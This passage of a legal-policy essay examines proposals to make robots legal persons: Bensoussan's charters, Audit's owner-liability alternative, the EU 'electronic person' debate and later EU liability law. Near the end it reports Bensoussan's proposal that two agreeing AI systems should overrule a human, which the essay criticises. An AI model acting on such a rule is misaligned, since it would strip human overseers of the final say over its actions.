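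Both versions of the charter make insurance compulsory, so an insurer might well pay under those orders too. The order would then mainly decide whose insurer pays, and so whose premiums rise. But Bensoussan does not say in article 8 who must take out the policy, so the neighbour cannot be sure that the person at the top of the list is insured.

### Why Audit chooses the owner

Audit's system is easier to apply because it starts from who can reliably pay. He accepts that the user, who benefits from the robot, is in some ways the obvious person to hold liable. But it may be hard to establish who the robot was working for at the time of an accident, and that person may have no money. In the example, the user could be the patient or the care company. Ownership is more stable, so the law can require owners to carry insurance. Audit would hold owners liable even if they had lent or rented the robot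 to someone else. Otherwise, he fears, rental companies would use standard contract clauses to pass the risk to uninsured customers.

Audit's ship-style register would also record each sale of a robot and perhaps any loans secured on it. It resembles the register Bensoussan wants, except that an entry leads to an existing person who owes money instead of creating a new legal person.

Audit would keep makers liable for errors in what they programmed and for some learned behaviour. If a robot teaches itself a movement that directly injures people, its makers should have foreseen and blocked that danger, even if they could not predict how the robot would learn the movement. It is harder to foresee that a robot will leave a basket on a landing. Audit argues that holding makers liable for such unforeseeable behaviour would punish them for the robot's ability to learn, which makes it useful. Makers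 would instead contribute to the compensation fund.

This is the weakest part of his proposal. The care company cannot inspect or change the learning algorithm, but the maker can. Audit relies on reputation to keep makers careful, since nobody will buy a robot known to be dangerous. But buyers may not hear about rare accidents, and the people who get hurt are often not the buyers. Makers would have a better reason to take care if those whose robots cause more accidents had to pay more into the fund. The neighbour would still have just one simple claim to make.

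### Audit's dilemma

Audit's main objection to robot personality concerns the robot's capital. If the robot can pay no more than its capital, victims lose compensation, nine tenths of it in the example. He asks what the robot's personality was for if people must pay the rest. Its supporters had argued that autonomy makes it wrong, or impossible, to hold people liable for what a robot does. They admit that it is neither wrong nor impossible when they send the victim back to those same people for the rest.

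He finds it surprising that the Bensoussans want both legal personhood for robots and a cascade of liability. People usually create companies to limit their liability. Those who fund a robot will expect the same protection, but the 2014 charter placed them second in line to pay. In the example, the bank could provide €20,000 and then owe €200,000, which few banks would accept. Taking the funders off the list in 2015 solved this problem but also removed a source of money for victims.

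In Planète Robots' *Réflexions sur la personne robot* (2018), Bensoussan denied that he wanted to excuse manufacturers. The cascade supports that denial, since claims can still be brought against them. But the robot's own liability matters less as the cascade keeps more people liable.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem either. If the robot pays the premiums out of its capital, it spends the money meant to compensate victims. At a hypothetical premium of €2,000 a year, capital of €20,000 would run out after ten years, and the robot would then be uninsured. If the owner pays the premiums, Audit argues, it would be simpler to make the owner directly liable to the victim.

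### What Bensoussan could reply

Part of Audit's argument goes too far, because two persons can coherently answer for the same damage. Parents answer for their children and employers for their employees, and nobody concludes that children or employees should be things. Audit anticipates the comparison with parents and replies that a robot's personality has no purpose if somebody else pays for everything the robot does. This would be a bad argument about children, because they need legal personality for much more than paying compensation. They inherit, own things and have rights that a court can enforce against their parents.

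A robot person under the charter does hardly any of this. Bensoussan could give it more to do, such as signing contracts on its owner's behalf. Audit considers that unnecessary too, because a vending machine sells drinks for a company without being the company's legal agent. So the dilemma is strong against the robot person Bensoussan described, which has a single express right. It would be weaker against one that earned money and traded on its own account, but he has not proposed that in the charter.

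He could also argue that victims would have a single defendant. The neighbour would claim from the robot without having to work out whether the fault lay with the patient, the care company or one of several suppliers. The robot's insurer could then recover money from whoever was responsible. This is an advantage over the cascade in his own charters, where the neighbour might have to pursue four different parties, but not over Audit's system, in which the neighbour claims from the owner.

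A better reply is that the money would be set aside in advance. Audit concedes that this capital would be available at once, but says that insurance achieves nearly the same result. He may be underestimating one benefit. If the care company goes bankrupt, its creditors can take its money, but not capital that belonged to the robot. The €20,000 would still be there for the neighbour, but it is only a tenth of what the neighbour needs, and compulsory insurance backed by a fund would also ensure that victims are paid when an owner is bankrupt. Lawmakers could also require owners to pay a deposit into a protected account reserved for victims.

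Bensoussan's remark about two cars that learn different things suggests another argument for making robots legal persons. If each robot becomes unique, its insurance should perhaps depend on what it has learned, and its records could help an insurer set the price. That could be a good way to insure robots, but it wouldn't require legal personhood. Motor insurance already covers individual cars, each with its own registration number, and the law still treats them as things.

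## The European debate on electronic persons

In paragraph 59(f) of its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (16 February 2017), the European Parliament raised the possibility that, in the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

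In the resolution, the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to "explore, analyse and consider" six options. The last was the status of electronic person, which the resolution did not itself create. As the law firm Dentons explained, the Commission could refuse the request if it gave reasons. Members also stated in paragraph 56 that, at least for the present, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot.

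The Parliament saw much the same problem as Bensoussan. Members thought the traditional rules would not identify who should pay once robots made autonomous decisions, and that robots learning from their own experience would behave in unique and unforeseeable ways. But the other five options address this problem without making robots persons. They include compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register linking each robot's number to its fund. Anyone dealing with a robot could look up who had paid into the fund and how far it covered damage to property.

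### How the two proposals compare

In a March 2017 column, Alain Bensoussan Avocats' *Les droits de l'homme de l'intelligence artificielle*, Bensoussan treated the electronic person as the status he had been proposing. He wrote that the need for it was becoming more pressing. The two proposals have less in common than this suggests:

| Feature | Robot person | Electronic person |
|---|---|---|
| Which robots | Those that decide and move on their own | At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots |
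| When | Increasingly urgent | In the long run |
| Identification | Name, number and IP address | Not mentioned; a registration number is a separate option |
| Money | Capital and insurance | Not mentioned; insurance and funds are separate options |
| Legal representative | A human or a company | Not mentioned |
| Liability | Several versions; in 2021, the robot is liable without fault | The robot makes good any damage it causes |
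| Rights | Digital dignity | Not mentioned |
| Records | Required | Recommended for advanced robots, whatever their status |
| Human control | Emergency stop | Required at all times, whatever the robot's status |

Bensoussan sets out a fairly complete legal design for electronic persons, while the Parliament's version is one sentence about liability. His column quotes the rapporteur, Mady Delvaux, as saying they would have "rights and duties", but paragraph 59(f) includes only the duty to compensate for damage.

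The Parliament also wanted protections for victims that would have limited any such status. Under paragraph 52, a future law should not restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent caused it. If a robot with €20,000 of capital had injured a neighbour who was owed €200,000, somebody else or an insurer would have had to pay the remaining €180,000.

### Bensoussan and Mady Delvaux

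The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots in January 2015. Delvaux, the member from Luxembourg responsible for drafting the Parliament's text, produced a draft report dated 31 May 2016. The Parliament had not yet voted on the matter when Bensoussan wrote that October, in Alain Bensoussan Avocats' *La robotique et l'intelligence artificielle à usage civil*, that it wanted to make robots electronic persons.

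The one documented link between Delvaux and Bensoussan from 2016 is the preface she wrote to Bensoussan and Bensoussan's *Comparative handbook* (2016), in which members of the Lexing network surveyed robot law in 17 countries. The firm's page for the book describes her as chair of the Legal Affairs Committee, but Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) lists her as rapporteur. Bruno Bonnell, chairman of the investment firm Robolution Capital, also wrote a preface to the handbook.

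In June 2017 Bensoussan told Auvray that the Parliament, its committee and Delvaux deserved congratulations for drawing up a route towards "what we call the robot person". The preface shows that Delvaux was willing to support a book he had directed, but not that she got the idea of an electronic person from him. That idea had been in European discussions since at least 2012.

He also overstated what the Parliament had done. He told Auvray that it had expressly asked for a directive to eventually give robots legal personality. The Parliament had asked for legislation on robots, but only for an assessment of legal personality. In his July 2018 column for Planète Robots, he traced the debate to a European Commission proposal, though the Commission had never made one. By autumn 2020, he was telling Planète Robots that the Parliament had enshrined the idea in 2017 and that fewer and fewer people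 opposed it.

### What the French parliament heard

Opponents in France had spoken out before Delvaux finished her draft. On 10 December 2015 the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology held a public hearing, recorded in Le Déaut and Sido's *Les robots et la loi* (2016). Bensoussan was not among the listed speakers. Renaud Champion, who was coordinating the Symop white paper with him, came closest to making his case. Champion asked why a robot's personality could not resemble a company's, but also said that no existing system could properly be called autonomous.

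The roboticists talked mainly about what robots could not do. Raja Chatila explained that where people see a desk, a robot detects a mass of points that might be an obstacle. At an American competition that June, humanoid robots had fallen over while trying to open a door. Jean-Pierre Merlet, who develops devices to help elderly and disabled people, said robots became very stupid as soon as their surroundings changed a little. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer thought the danger of autonomous machines such as drones came more from their stupidity than from their intelligence.

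In 2015 this was useful evidence against giving robots a new status, but it has dated. In its conclusions, the office went further than the roboticists and said that nothing indicated robots would ever have real autonomy in their decisions, a claim that would be hard to defend in 2026.

The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron pointed out that robots of the same model send what they learn to a remote server and update themselves from it. If one makes a mistake, the others would have made it too, so it makes little sense to hold that robot responsible. Better technology does not remove this problem. Bensoussan's example of the two cars assumes that the others would not have made the same mistake. Which is true depends on how the manufacturer designs the learning. But if a thousand robots share everything they learn, it is hard to see why the law should treat them as a thousand persons.

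Stéphane Pénet, who spoke for French insurers, saw no need for a special liability law for robots and called the idea illusory and utopian. He cited the Badinter law on road accidents, under which the insurer of a vehicle involved in an accident compensates the victim first and then tries to recover the money from somebody else. The victim is compensated whether the driver was steering or reading a newspaper. Pénet assumed that somebody would always be in charge of the vehicle, which may not be true of every robot. Even so, he showed that victims can be paid quickly before anyone settles who or what made the decision.

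Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at Douai, called legal personality for robots a "false debate". She said conscious or intelligent robots did not exist, and that discussing their legal status distracted from more urgent questions, such as whether to leave an elderly person alone with a robot. She accepted that the law had a gap for driverless cars beyond a certain level of autonomy, but thought courts could adapt most existing rules.

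Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the office's president, closed the hearing by saying that most speakers agreed robots should not have legal personality. In March 2016 the office recommended adapting existing legislation case by case.

### Nevejans's study and the open letter

Nevejans soon put her objections to the European Parliament in a study commissioned by its Legal Affairs Committee. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, which the Parliament published in October 2016, she advised members to drop the idea of legal personality for robots, which she thought unhelpful and inappropriate. She was more favourable to other parts of Delvaux's draft and welcomed its proposed charter of ethical principles. The committee still kept the proposal for electronic persons.

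By early 2018 the Commission was preparing its first communication on artificial intelligence and robotics, and Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots. In her appeal for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she explained that she had written an open letter, modelled on one by Elon Musk, to fight this "drift". TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April and gives the number of signatories as 156, including the roboticist Sanja Dogramadzi. They came from 14 countries, according to Gizmodo, and worked in fields including robotics, law, medicine and ethics. The number of signatories later reached 220.

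The signatories called the electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had "a superficial understanding" of their unpredictability and learning (The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*). According to the RENFORCE Blog (2018), they also rejected the assumption that humans could not be held liable for what a self-learning robot did.

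They then went through the legal models that a robot's status might follow:

- **Natural persons.** A robot would acquire human rights, which would conflict with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
- **Companies.** A corporate person has human beings behind it who represent and direct it, as UP' Magazine quotes the letter.
- **Trusts.** A human trustee would still have to manage the robot's affairs, and the arrangement would be complicated without settling who was liable.

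The argument about human rights is the weakest of these, because neither Bensoussan's charter nor paragraph 59(f) would give robots the rights of a natural person. The argument about companies is stronger. A robot person would have a legal representative, but a company's directors both represent the company and decide what it does. Bensoussan wants a new status for robots precisely because nobody decides everything they do, so a robot's representative might learn of a decision only after a victim made a claim.

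Later critics also questioned the comparison with companies. In *Robot as Legal Person*, the Brazilian legal scholar Sergio Avila Negri found that some arguments for electronic persons describe robots as if they were human, while the rest are more pragmatic but rely mainly on the model of the corporation.

### Bensoussan's reply

Bensoussan answered the letter in his July 2018 column, which quotes the letter's passage on human rights and denies that the status would make robots equal to humans or excuse manufacturers. The point about manufacturers was new, but he had denied that robots would be equal to humans in almost the same words a year earlier, in Lexing's *Le droit des robots de l'I.A. et la robohumanité*, where he also said that robots had neither consciousness nor feeling.

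His reply deals with the objection about human rights, at least for the status he was describing in 2018. But he undermined that reply two years later, when he told Planète Robots that a robot person's rights and duties would make it "more or less" like a natural person.

The cascade supports Bensoussan's assurance about manufacturers, but critics had some reason to worry. Under paragraph 59(c) of the resolution, the Commission was to consider limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. This option was separate from the proposal for electronic persons, so rejecting legal personality for robots would not have removed it.

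In his column, Bensoussan did not answer the argument about companies. To show that robots were more than machines, he cited figures on IBM's Watson finding some cancers more often than oncologists did. But a system can diagnose better than a doctor and still have a maker and a hospital that can pay for its mistakes. He also cited Delvaux's explanation that the aim was to clarify complicated legislation so that victims could get compensation. Nevejans wanted this too, but disagreed that it required a new kind of legal person.

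### What the EU did instead

The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and the Parliament itself abandoned the idea on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for artificial intelligence, members said AI systems did not need legal personality. They accepted that it might be impossible to trace harm to a particular human decision, but said the law could still make those who created, maintained or controlled the risk liable. Under their proposal, operators of high-risk systems would have been liable even if they were not at fault, and would have needed insurance.

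This answers the argument from decisional freedom, because somebody decided to put the robot in a warehouse or a patient's flat, even though it may well do something there that nobody chose. The change came within weeks of the interview in which Bensoussan said the Parliament had enshrined his idea.

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which grades uses of artificial intelligence by risk. Bensoussan told Rozenfeld that June that the draft was "pertinent" but incomplete. He liked its common rules for all sectors and thought a risk-based approach was the only possible one. But he compared it to the rules for putting medicines on the market and considered it a short-term measure. He would have started with a charter of general principles, closer to what the Parliament had proposed, and would have dealt with liability, dignity, robot personality and who should have the last word.

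He was right that the draft left liability largely to other laws, and the final AI Act of 2024 did not change that. The Act puts duties on the people and organisations that supply or use AI systems, and does not make the systems legal persons.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive does more for victims. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The neighbour who tripped over the care robot's laundry basket would still have to prove a defect. But if the technology made that excessively difficult, and a defect was likely, the court would have to presume one. The directive therefore narrows the gap that most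 concerned Bensoussan, which arises in cases where nobody has done anything wrong.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The no-fault liability for operators that the Parliament wanted in 2020 has not become EU law either. Victims who want to sue a robot's owner or user therefore still depend mainly on national law, which in France includes liability for things.

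### Driverless cars and the last word

Bensoussan found better evidence for his theory in French law on driverless cars. He told Rozenfeld that under the ordinance of 14 April 2021, the manufacturer is responsible for a self-driving car much as parents are responsible for their children. He saw this as implicit recognition of robot personality.

Sophie Touhadian-Giely, a lawyer at the car-parts maker Valeo, had come close to this view at the 2015 hearing. She thought it inconsistent to let drivers hand over all the driving yet hold them fully responsible, and said that responsibility should logically pass to the system. This is a good reason to stop blaming the driver, but not to make the car a person, because the manufacturer can take responsibility, as it does under the ordinance. Bensoussan called this arrangement a legal fiction, but a car with its own name and capital would also be one.

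Bensoussan proposed that two artificial intelligences should overrule a human when they agree. He expected them to disagree extremely rarely, so people would hardly ever have the last word. He said that self-driving cars already contained early applications of such rules.

The rule depends on the two systems being independent. If both learned from the same data, they may agree because they share an error, much as Tisseron's robots would all make the same mistake. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override it. For some biometric identification systems, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is nearly the reverse of Bensoussan's rule.

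Bensoussan forecast that robots would have an equivalent of legal personality within ten years, a period that ends in June 2031. EU legislation has moved away from this so far. A compulsory register with separate insurance for each robot might count as an "equivalent", but the robots would still legally be things.
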